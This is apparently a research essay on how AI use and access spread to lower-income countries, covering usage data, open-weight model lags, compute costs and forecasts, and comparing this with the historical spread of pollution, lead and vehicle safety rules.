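Counting visits to AI websites avoids the many assumptions about computers and phones. The World Bank used such counts to find that middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. Web traffic is a fairly good guide for those months because OpenAI didn't release a phone app until May 2023. Later counts miss people who use the app, which probably matters most in countries where few people own a computer.

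Middle-income countries produced half the ChatGPT traffic but have almost three-quarters of the world's people, while high-income countries have about 17%. If nearly all the remaining traffic came from high-income countries, people there used ChatGPT three to four times as much as people in middle-income countries. The lower number excludes China's population, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. The World Bank economists Yan Liu and He Wang found in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024) that low-income countries, with nearly a tenth of the world's population, produced less than 1% of traffic to AI tools in March 2024.

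Traffic counts are also less reliable for small countries. When Liu and Wang ranked countries by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users produced this result.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of Claude use based on its own records. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations on Claude's website and app. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so an index of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

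The population in this calculation can't be that of the whole world. India produced 7.2% of Claude use, and dividing this by its index of 0.27 implies that India has about 27% of the working-age population, but its actual share of the world total is about 19%. The calculation most likely excludes people in China and other countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so an index of 1 is the average for countries that can use it.

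Singapore uses AI 17 times as much per person as India, according to Anthropic's index. In Microsoft's estimates for early 2025, the share of people who use AI was only about four times as high in Singapore as in India. One reason for the difference may be that Anthropic counts conversations, which gives heavy users more weight, while Microsoft counts people. If so, the difference fits the pattern of earlier technologies, which reached poorer countries but were used less there. It could also reflect who uses Claude, since programmers use it heavily and most AI users in India may prefer another chatbot.

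A later edition, Anthropic (2026), covers conversations from November 2025. Across countries, 1% more income per person went with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude five times as much per person. Anthropic concluded that income explains uneven adoption well. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, disputes this for middle-income countries. When he divided the countries into three equal groups by income, the relationship largely disappeared among the 38 in the middle. One outlier was the Seychelles, whose extremely high index probably reflects people elsewhere routing their internet traffic through the islands.

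Strauss's result shows that income poorly predicts how much AI a particular middle-income country uses, so two governments with similar budgets may face very different levels of AI use. The result is still consistent with the worldwide pattern, because income varies less within a group of countries than across the whole world and therefore explains less of the difference in use.

### Companies and their workers

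The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that companies in developing countries have adopted AI at rates similar to those in the United States. This seems to conflict with another of the report's findings, that developing countries persistently lag in using AI and that their different mix of jobs explains only part of the lag.

The two findings are compatible if the first counts companies and the second reflects what workers do. Suppose that 20% of companies in both a rich and a poor country use AI. In the rich country, 90 of every 100 workers work for the kind of company that surveys cover, and half the staff of an adopting company use AI, so there are nine AI users per 100 workers. In the poor country, only 20 of every 100 workers work for such companies, and a quarter of the staff of an adopting company use AI, so there is one AI user per 100 workers.

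The numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference in coverage. For its regular Enterprise Surveys, the World Bank interviews managers of registered businesses with at least five employees, excluding farms. In lower-income countries, most people work on farms or in small unregistered businesses.

Poorer countries lag in AI use partly because a smaller share of their workers have office jobs, where chatbots are most useful. But people in these countries also use AI less than people with similar jobs elsewhere. An accountant in a rich country is more likely to have a reliable connection, digital records to analyse and an employer who pays for the software. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the constraints, and a faster internet connection would ease only some of these.

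People who use AI at work in developing countries belong to a narrow group. Fan and Nguyen (2026), two researchers at the International Monetary Fund, used five rounds of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026, to estimate how much AI saves in labour costs in different occupations. In developing economies, almost all of the value came from a small group of professionals. This is consistent with similar adoption rates among companies, since a company needs only one such professional to count as an adopter. However, the data cover only Claude, which is popular with programmers, so they will tend to make the group look narrower than it is.

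A few doctors, loan officers or civil servants who use AI can still expose many other people to it. Fan and Nguyen measure savings in labour costs, so their results don't show how many people depend on these professionals' decisions.

### Delegating whole tasks

Countries also differ in how people use Claude. Appel and colleagues divided conversations into two broad types, automation and augmentation. In automation, a user hands Claude a task to complete, with little discussion or with some feedback along the way. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check their work.

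Even after adjusting for each country's mix of tasks, Appel and colleagues found that users in countries with low Claude use were more likely to delegate complete tasks, while those in high-use countries worked with it more collaboratively. The adjustment matters because people may delegate code more readily than an essay, and coding makes up more than half of Claude use in India but only about a third worldwide.

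This could be a safety concern, since a user who accepts a finished answer has fewer chances to notice a mistake. But a conversation doesn't show what the user does afterwards. An engineer in Lagos may delegate a program and then test it, while someone in Singapore may discuss a contract with Claude at length and still sign a bad one. The few people who use Claude in a low-use country may also be more experienced than the average user elsewhere, which would make delegation less risky.

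As AI spread, the share of conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal discussion rose from 27% to 39% worldwide in the eight months to August 2025. Appel and colleagues suggest that better models or growing trust could explain the rise. They used Claude models to classify the conversations. The newer model classified 49% of conversations as automation and the older one 45%, but the increase appeared with both.

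### Use that the figures miss

In Africa, a growing number of people use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that is free and doesn't require a credit card. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there is two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributes this partly to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. A free product can change a country's AI use quickly. Misra and colleagues found that the share of working-age people using AI in China rose from 8% to 20% within months of DeepSeek releasing a new model in January 2025.

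DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so a hospital or start-up can download one and run it on its own server. Microsoft's figures count visits to the chatbot's website and do not include this kind of use. Neither do website traffic data or Anthropic's records.

Products that local companies build on hosted models are almost as hard to find in usage data. Appel and colleagues also studied the software connection that businesses use to build Claude into their own products. They found that 77% of that use was automation, compared with about half on Claude's website and app. They did not publish the business figures by country, so if a clinic in Malawi adopted a diagnostic tool built on Claude, the clinic's use would not appear in Anthropic's figures for Malawi.

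## How soon will the most capable AI reach lower-income countries?

People in lower-income countries can usually use a new frontier model on the day it goes on sale if they have an internet connection and can pay for a subscription. A well-funded institution there will probably need one to two years before it can run an equally capable model on local computers. Lower-income countries will probably take five to twenty years to use AI as heavily as rich countries do today.

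These forecasts differ because the delay has different causes in each case. Foreign companies and governments decide who may use a hosted model. Running a model locally depends on developers publishing the weights and on the supply of chips. Heavy use depends mostly on conditions inside the country, such as electricity, skills and management.

### Extending the historical trend

The records of older technologies offer an obvious way to forecast the arrival of AI. Fink and colleagues fitted trend lines that relate a technology's adoption lag to its year of invention, counted from 1820. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts as the invention of generative AI, their line for developing economies gives:

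exp(4.538 − 0.0122 × 202) ≈ 8 years

They fitted another line to inventions since 1990 only, which gives:

exp(11.53 − 0.0544 × 202) ≈ 1.7 years

Developing economies would therefore adopt generative AI in 2030 or in 2024, depending on which line one extends.

The eight-year forecast also implies, absurdly, that rich countries would adopt generative AI two years after poor ones, because the line fitted to all technologies gives advanced economies a lag of about 10 years. Lags in developing economies started higher and fell faster, so the two lines cross for inventions of about 1980, and the gap reverses after that. The crossing date depends heavily on the three mobile networks invented since 1990. Without them, the lines give a lag of about 12 years for both groups and don't cross until 2027.

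The line for all technologies also fits individual recent inventions badly. It gives developing economies a lag of 13 years for the internet, 9 for 4G and 18 for solar power, whereas the estimated averages for all countries are 6, 2 and 56 years. The small standard errors of the line for recent inventions are misleading because its 78 country estimates come from only three technologies. Both lines also leave out some of the fastest adopters, because a lag of zero or less has no logarithm. The regressions omit 38 estimates for this reason, which makes the forecasts somewhat too long.

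Choosing a date of invention is also difficult. AI researchers might choose 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The table shows what each date implies for developing economies.

| Invention | Lag, all technologies (years) | Implied adoption | Lag, inventions since 1990 (years) | Implied adoption |
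|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 9.0 | 2021 | 3.0 | 2015 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8.5 | 2025 | 2.3 | 2019 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 8.0 | 2030 | 1.7 | 2024 |

The choice hardly changes the lag, but it moves the predicted year of adoption by almost a decade. Depending on the line and starting date, one could defend any of six years between 2015 and 2030.

People in virtually every country tried ChatGPT within days of its release, so first access took less time than even the shortest of these lags. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and about 20% after that. Their adoption lags measure something slightly different from first access, and there are not yet enough years of data to estimate an adoption lag for AI.

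Past lags are a better guide to direction than to the number of years, because most of the delay came from countries having to buy ships, string wires or build masts before they could use the technology. ChatGPT arrived on phones and networks that people already had, so a better forecast has to start from whatever still causes delay.

### Access by permission

A company can open a hosted model to every country it serves at once, so most of the remaining delay in access comes from decisions about who may use it. For example, Tabios (2026) reported in *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic disabled two of its most capable models worldwide after receiving a US export-control directive in June 2026.

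Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their preview versions, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what it called trusted US organisations. An unnamed source in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) said there were more than 100 of them, including many of the largest American companies. Constantin (2026) noted in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the other model, Fable 5, remained restricted.

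The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department had lifted them by 1 July without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). They also provoked a lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs objected to limits on foreign access to Project Glasswing, according to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026). Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early use of Mythos to find and fix security flaws.

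An interruption of under three weeks does little harm to a country's development, and at first it affected most Americans too. The order in which access returned is more worrying for lower-income countries. If the EU's cyber agency could lose access while American companies kept it, a central bank in Dhaka or Lusaka is unlikely to be among the first to get it. The restricted models were also good at finding security flaws, so organisations still waiting for access faced a greater risk from attackers who obtained similar tools first.

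The episode also shows that access to a hosted model can be withdrawn. Describing adoption as a lag assumes that a technology stays once it arrives, as telephone exchanges mostly did. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) notes that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but that the United States and China largely control its infrastructure. Most of those users could therefore lose access to a model because of a foreign government's decision.

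### How far open-weight models trail

A country that wants a model nobody can withdraw has to run an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December 2026 how far the best of these trailed closed models. For each one, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of many tests. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

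Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, but the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

Other researchers have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI, applied a similar index to cybersecurity in October 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, separates nine benchmarks with public questions from eight with secret questions.

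| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier average | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

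Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmark questions, and some of those questions end up in its training data. The results on private benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, such as answering a Malawian farmer's question about a local pest. For most purposes, a lag of four to ten months is a reasonable assumption.

It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown from three months to four, and the LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up"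 because closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

Developers may also stop releasing their best models openly. The World Bank reports that 56% of "notable" models released in 2020 were open, compared with about 40% in 2025. It counts a model as notable if it was state of the art, widely cited or widely used. The Bank describes the decline as steady, although its chart shows a rise to 50% in 2023. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, has paused work on its largest one and released its successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

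A falling share of open-weight models doesn't mean a growing lag, because one excellent release a year would matter more to a hospital in Kampala than fifty mediocre ones. There are also signs of support for open weights. Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory returned to them in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. But lower-income countries have no control over either decision. Models they have already downloaded will keep working, but the World Bank warns that these will become outdated, and that this matters most for fraud detection and cyberdefence. Barry also found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI found in general capability.

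### The computers needed to run one

Downloading a model is free, but running a very large one requires expensive hardware. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill ten chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would leave some room for users' conversations.

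AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says demand still exceeds supply. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the sixteen chips would cost $480,000, before the cost of servers, cooling, backup power and engineers. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would fit on one eight-chip server, whose chips would cost half as much. It uses only 55 billion parameters for any one piece of text, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the server still has to hold all 1.1 trillion.

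A large bank, a university or a ministry in a lower-middle-income country could afford this, but a district clinic could not. Serving a whole population would take far more. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that even Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

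Most of the world's AI chips are outside lower-income countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. An organisation without its own chips can rent them abroad and run an open-weight model on them. It then controls which version it uses but still depends on a foreign cloud company. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) adds that African businesses relying on chips abroad face slower responses, data-transfer fees and extra compliance work.

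Cheap electricity does little to help lower-income countries get the most capable AI sooner. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20% between them, because hardware, which sells at a world price, makes up most of the cost. He argues that developing countries lack credible institutions more than cheap power, by which he means stable regulation, enforceable rules on data, reliable power contracts and access to finance. His model concerns countries that want to sell computing power to foreigners, who may be harder to reassure than domestic users, but a data centre serving domestic users also needs finance and reliable power.

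These costs apply to models near the frontier, but the price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly. According to the World Bank, processing a million tokens (pieces of text) with a model as capable as the original ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. Some useful models are now small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal. Lower-income countries can therefore catch up with the frontier of a few years ago while remaining behind the current one.

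### Shorter lags and larger gaps

A simple model shows how a country can trail the frontier by less time and yet fall further behind in capability. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, proposes an equation for a country that imports foreign AI. With simpler letters, it is:

dA/dt = k(F − A)

F is the capability of the world's most advanced AI, A is the capability in use in the importing country, and k is the yearly rate at which the country closes the gap between them. In Tritsaris's version, k depends partly on openness to trade, foreign investment and the skills of the workforce. The equation describes continuous change, so if k = 1 and F stayed constant, the gap would shrink by 63% in the first year.

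Now suppose that the frontier grows at a constant rate g. The follower eventually grows at the same rate and stays at a constant share s of the frontier. Putting A = sF into the equation gives gs = k(1 − s), so:

s = k/(k + g)

The lag is the time the frontier took to grow from the follower's present level to its own. It equals:

ln(1 + g/k)/g years

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any particular country.

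| Catch-up rate k | Frontier growth g | Follower's share of the frontier | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11% | 1.10 |

With k = 1, faster progress at the frontier cuts the lag from 0.69 to 0.55 years but lowers the follower from a half to a third of the frontier's level. The follower uses more recent AI but is relatively further behind, because each year of progress makes a bigger difference. The lag can never exceed 1/k years, however slowly the frontier advances, so a short lag may reflect the speed of the frontier more than the follower's success.

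Growth rates of this size are plausible. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which corresponds to g = 1.2. But capability may not grow at the same rate as computing power, and no single number measures it well.

Mozilla's estimates show the same effect in task length. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time and the lag both fell to three months, the ratio would rise to 2.

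With older technologies, adoption lags similarly shrank while gaps in use widened. The causes may differ, though, because the model has only one kind of capability and doesn't separate when a technology first arrives from how intensively it is used.

The model's weakest assumption is that k stays constant when the frontier speeds up. If k doubles whenever g doubles, the follower keeps its share of the frontier and the lag halves. Something like this happens with hosted AI systems, because a provider can upgrade all its customers on the same day. Organisations can't retrain their staff or replace their record systems that quickly, so the model describes the spread of AI use more convincingly than the spread of access.

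### How quickly use could deepen

Some evidence suggests that AI could spread through poorer economies faster than earlier technologies did. By mid-2023, according to Fink and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 500 million users a month. People can learn to use a chatbot by asking it questions, which they could not do with a tractor. The World Bank finds that programmers in some developing countries are nearly as active in AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as those in rich countries. India has more of this activity than any advanced economy in the Bank's sample except the United States, though it also has a much larger population. With AI, agronomists who cannot write code can now build an advice service for local farmers.

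In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect a slower process. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will mostly determine the pace of its effects. If they are right, a hospital may have an excellent diagnostic model for years before it reorganises its wards, records and staff around it.

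How soon the most capable AI reaches lower-income countries depends mainly on whether AI can supply what organisations usually need before they can make good use of a new technology. It can already supply some expertise and training, but it cannot bring electricity to a clinic, and a more capable model does not by itself settle who is responsible when a diagnosis is wrong. The World Bank similarly says that a health worker's diagnostic app is useless without a smartphone, power to charge it, a connection and training. It concludes that such domestic obstacles may hold back many developing countries more than geopolitics does.

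Recent figures on use support the view that AI will spread more slowly. Chatbots have had free versions since 2022 and have improved greatly, yet Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI in the Global South rose by only about three percentage points in the year to mid-2026. Better and cheaper models have not been enough to spread use quickly. But this evidence mostly concerns people who choose to open a chatbot. Use could rise much faster if phone makers, banks and governments built AI into services that people already have.

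Governments can remove some of the obstacles at modest cost. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) argues that indebted countries have little money for expensive AI industries but can still encourage adoption by improving governance and the business environment. Such reforms have usually taken years, even where governments wanted them.

### A range for each forecast

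The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. Each applies to typical lower-income countries, and the slowest will take longer.

Lower-income countries normally get access to a frontier model the day it goes on general sale. When a developer or government restricts a model to selected organisations, others will probably get something similar within about a year, either because the developer widens access or because an open-weight model catches up. A lasting export ban or an end to open-weight releases could make the wait much longer.

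A well-funded institution will probably be able to run a model equal to today's frontier in one to two years. This estimate allows four to ten months for an open-weight equivalent to appear and another six to twelve months to raise the money, buy the chips and install them. An ordinary hospital or company will more likely need three to six years. If we assume that the hardware cost of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the $480,000 system would cost about $18,000 after three years.

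Lower-income countries will probably take five to twenty years to use AI in clinics, banks, schools and offices as much as rich countries did in 2026. The five-year estimate is based on current trends. In early 2025, about 8% of working-age Kenyans used AI. At the Global South's recent growth rate of about 20% a year, Kenya would reach the Global North's early-2025 level of 23% around 2031. These figures count everyone who uses AI at all, so deeper use should take longer in most countries. The twenty-year estimate assumes slow progress on the domestic obstacles that the World Bank describes, such as unreliable power and a lack of training. About ten years seems most likely, but rich countries will also be using AI more by then, so a country could reach their 2026 level and still be further behind them than it is today.

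## How far behind a technology did its safety rules arrive?

Safety rules spread from country to country as technologies do, and researchers can date their adoption in much the same way. Poorer countries have usually passed such rules later than rich ones, but at a lower level of income than the first adopters had when they passed theirs. Enforcement is harder to date. It sometimes began almost as soon as the rule passed, sometimes began decades later, and sometimes lapsed.

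### Limits on pollution from coal

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs and cause acid rain. In *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, Lovely and Popp (2008) looked for the year each country first limited these emissions. They covered the 50 countries that got at least 10% of their electricity from coal and found dates for 45.

Japan and the United States were the first to limit sulphur dioxide, in 1970. Six countries had limits before 1980, and all of them except the Philippines then had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 per person in 1995 dollars. Countries that adopted limits between 1980 and 2000 tended to do so at progressively lower incomes. By 2000, nearly four-fifths of the 39 countries in the main analysis had a limit, and their number had grown along the same S-shaped curve as the adoption of hybrid corn.

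Lovely and Popp conclude that "poor countries regulated sooner", meaning at an earlier stage of development. In calendar time, rich countries still regulated first. Most of the countries without a sulphur rule in 2000 were poor. Australia and New Zealand also had none, but their coal contains little sulphur. The Philippines regulated early because of its close relations with the United States, which included aid for environmental protection.

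### How pioneers made regulation cheaper

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. It is expensive and helps the plant's owner only by satisfying the law, so power companies rarely install one until a government makes them. The first governments to regulate had to wait for engineers to improve the equipment, while later ones could require equipment already on sale. Nearly all the scrubber makers in one international database were headquartered in the United States, Japan, Germany or Switzerland, and foreign companies had supplied every scrubber it listed in China.

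Lovely and Popp model a government that weighs public welfare against contributions from a coal lobby. In a small country whose companies can't pass costs on to customers, the government makes plants remove a share A of their emissions. With simpler letters, the equation is:

A = 1 − m(P − V)/V

P is the price of removing a unit of pollution. V is the value the government puts on avoiding that unit, and m is larger when regulation has less effect on how much electricity plants produce. Suppose V is 10 and m is 2. The government requires nothing if P is 15 or more. If P falls to 12, it requires plants to remove 60% of their pollution. Cheaper equipment can therefore lead to a rule even if voters are no richer or more worried about smoke.

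To measure how much technology was available each year, Lovely and Popp counted American patents for pollution-control equipment, keeping only inventions that someone had also patented abroad. They gave each patent a weight that depends on its age in years, s:

e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

The first factor accounts for obsolescence and the second for the time knowledge takes to spread. A new patent starts with a weight of 22%, which rises to a peak of 48% after four years and falls to 13% after twenty. The weighted total for sulphur equipment patents rose to about 2.4 times its 1980 level.

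They then estimated the yearly chance that a country without a rule would adopt one, using a hazard model:

h = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline chance that can change over time, and the x terms are characteristics such as income, openness to trade and coal production. Trade had two opposing effects. At the 1980 level of technology, an extra percentage point of imports relative to GDP raised the chance of a sulphur rule by about 17%, because importing countries had easier access to equipment. It also lowered the chance by about 30%, because companies competing with foreign producers can't easily raise prices to cover the cost of complying.

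Better access did not begin to outweigh this resistance until the early 1990s, when the stock of patents had roughly doubled. The coefficients imply that even at the highest level of technology in the data, one more point of openness raised the chance of adoption by only 3–5%.

Income had a much larger effect, even though imported technology made regulation possible at lower incomes. Each extra $1,372 of income per person, a tenth of the sample average, raised the yearly chance of adoption by 36%. At that rate, a country with an income of $15,000 per person was more than 20 times as likely to adopt a rule in a given year as an otherwise identical country with $1,000.

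These estimates come from about two dozen adoptions, which is few for a model with more than a dozen explanatory variables. When Lovely and Popp used German patents instead of American ones, the benefit of access almost disappeared with one measure of openness, but not with the other. The published version, *Trade, technology, and the environment* (Lovely and Popp, 2011), keeps the finding about access but also reports that protection from foreign competition led to earlier rules.

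Strict rules spread less widely than mild ones. Plants could meet the first limits on nitrogen oxides by changing how they burned coal, but the strictest limits required an expensive system to clean the exhaust. By 2000 the countries with strict limits were mostly rich or in Eastern Europe, where governments hoped to join the European Union. Access to foreign technology had no detectable effect on the adoption of these limits.

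The dates also show only when governments passed rules, not how strict the rules were or whether they were enforced. Mexico's 1993 sulphur limit was so lax that plants could meet it without scrubbers. Many Communist governments in Eastern Europe had strict environmental laws that they did not enforce, which is one reason Lovely and Popp begin their count there after communism.

### Rules that exporters wanted

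Trade can also give companies a reason to ask for regulation. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, dated each country's first car emission standard strict enough to require a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust. Only Japan and the United States had such a standard by 1976. The number of countries rose to 46 by 2000 and 67 by 2009, 36 of them developing countries, including Bangladesh and Nepal.

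In Saikawa's explanation, a carmaker that exports to a country with an emission standard has to fit catalytic converters to those cars. Because two production lines are expensive, it soon fits them to all its cars. At home it then competes with rivals that sell cheaper cars without converters, so it lobbies its government to require them.

Saikawa tested this on 129 countries between 1980 and 2000. In a typical year, about 1% of the countries without a standard adopted one. If all of a country's car exports went to countries with standards, the odds of adoption were six times as high as if none did, enough to raise a yearly chance of 1% to nearly 6%. Among developing countries alone, the odds were almost nine times as high, though that estimate is less precise. Neither foreign aid nor carbon dioxide emissions from transport, a stand-in for local air pollution, made a detectable difference.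 Adoption was thus more closely tied to commercial interests than to pollution, which is discouraging for countries with many cars but no car industry.

Saikawa also asked whether adopting a standard helped exporters. Saikawa reports that car exports were 120% higher when both trading partners had standards than when only the exporter did, but the coefficients in the paper's results table give about 98%. The difference was not statistically significant among developing countries. For lower-middle-income exporters, having a standard was associated with more than ten times the exports, which is too much for the standard itself to explain. Countries with fast-growing car industries may be more likely both to adopt standards and to export more cars.

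China adopted European standards in 2000 over the objections of many domestic carmakers. People Saikawa interviewed there said that companies with cleaner technology had lobbied for the standards. Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, point out that Chinese carmakers couldn't yet compete abroad, so export pressure alone can't explain the decision. They argue that a developing country can use a standard to force foreign carmakers that have invested there and want its customers to supply newer technology. In their data, foreign investment in the car industry made adoption much more likely.

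Other evidence suggests that standards attract technology. *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology* (Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins, 2015) estimates that tightening car standards by one step on the European scale increased the inflow of emission-control patents by around 14%. The effect depended on the distance between two countries' standards, not on how strict the recipient's were. But a government can only bargain this way if foreign companies want its market, an advantage that China had and Malawi lacks.

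### Leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, it eventually reached petrol pumps in every country. Workers at the factories that made the additive soon began to die, but Our World in Data's *Leaded gasoline phase-out* dates the first clinical evidence of harm from the fuel to 1969. It dates the first complete ban, in Japan, to 1986, while National Geographic gives 1980. The United States and Germany finished removing lead from petrol in 1996.

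In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol. All of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling it by 2006, 83 years after it first went on sale but only ten years after the United States stopped. Much of that 83-year delay came from the decades when rich countries didn't recognise the danger or didn't act on it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021.

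Countries that started phasing out leaded petrol late often finished quickly, because they could copy methods that others had tested. India began reducing lead in 1994 and finished in 2000, according to Down To Earth's *World freed from toxic leaded petrol*, whereas the United States took more than two decades. Removing lead was also cheap. Oil & Gas Journal's *World Bank urges lead phaseout* reported the Bank's estimate that it could cost about two cents a litre and that a committed country could finish within five years.

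From 2002, UNEP led a partnership that included campaigners and oil companies. It paid for tests in Ghana and Kenya that found dangerous levels of lead in children's blood, and it published a study to counter the belief that unleaded petrol ruins engines. Oil engineers helped African refineries convert. If a refinery refused, UNEP urged the government to import unleaded petrol instead. Enforcement was fairly easy because a country's petrol usually comes through a few refineries and ports, where an inspector can test it.

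Some companies profited from the delay. *Lead Gasoline Case Study* (2011), by the campaign group Probe International, describes how American refiners redirected leaded petrol to foreign markets while the United States was phasing it out. An early safety rule in one country can therefore increase the supply of the dangerous product to countries without such a rule. In 2010 Innospec, the last maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

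### Crash standards and second-hand cars

In 1998, the European Union began requiring new car models to pass frontal and side crash tests. India did so in 2017, and many countries still have no such rule. The Pan American Health Organization's (PAHO) *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* reports that just 35 countries have laws on all the main vehicle safety features. PAHO's *Safer vehicles* reports that only seven countries in the Americas have laws on both frontal and side impacts.

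Rules for new cars do little for a country where most people buy used ones. UNEP (2020) counted 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses exported between 2015 and 2018, 40% of them to Africa. A used car has at best the protections its maker built in, so its buyer gets older safety standards from another country. The Netherlands reviewed its own used-vehicle exports and found that most were 16 to 20 years old and lacked a valid roadworthiness certificate. Those bound for the Gambia averaged almost 19 years old.

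A country can improve the used cars it receives by setting conditions on imports. Morocco admitted only cars that were less than five years old and met the Euro 4 emission standard, and it received relatively modern ones. Other countries have followed. In July 2020, only four African countries had an emission standard for used imports, according to Brookings' *Figure of the week*. Two months later, the West African bloc ECOWAS agreed on standards for its members. Of the 128 countries covered in FIA Region I's *Regulatory Environment for Used Light-Duty Vehicles & Recommendations* (2024), 81 had weak or very weak rules in 2020, and 57 did in 2023. The rest had good or very good rules.

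Implementation has been much slower, at least for trucks and buses. Down To Earth's *HDVs projected to significantly grow in numbers with increasing economic activities* reports that 25 African countries had adopted standards for used heavy vehicles but only four had fully implemented them. Governments can also loosen their rules. UNEP notes that Gabon raised its age limit for imported cars from three years to five and then to ten. By contrast, Saikawa found no country that had repealed its emission standards for new cars. One likely reason is that carmakers who have paid for catalytic converters will defend a rule that binds their rivals, whereas an age limit mainly makes cars more expensive for voters.

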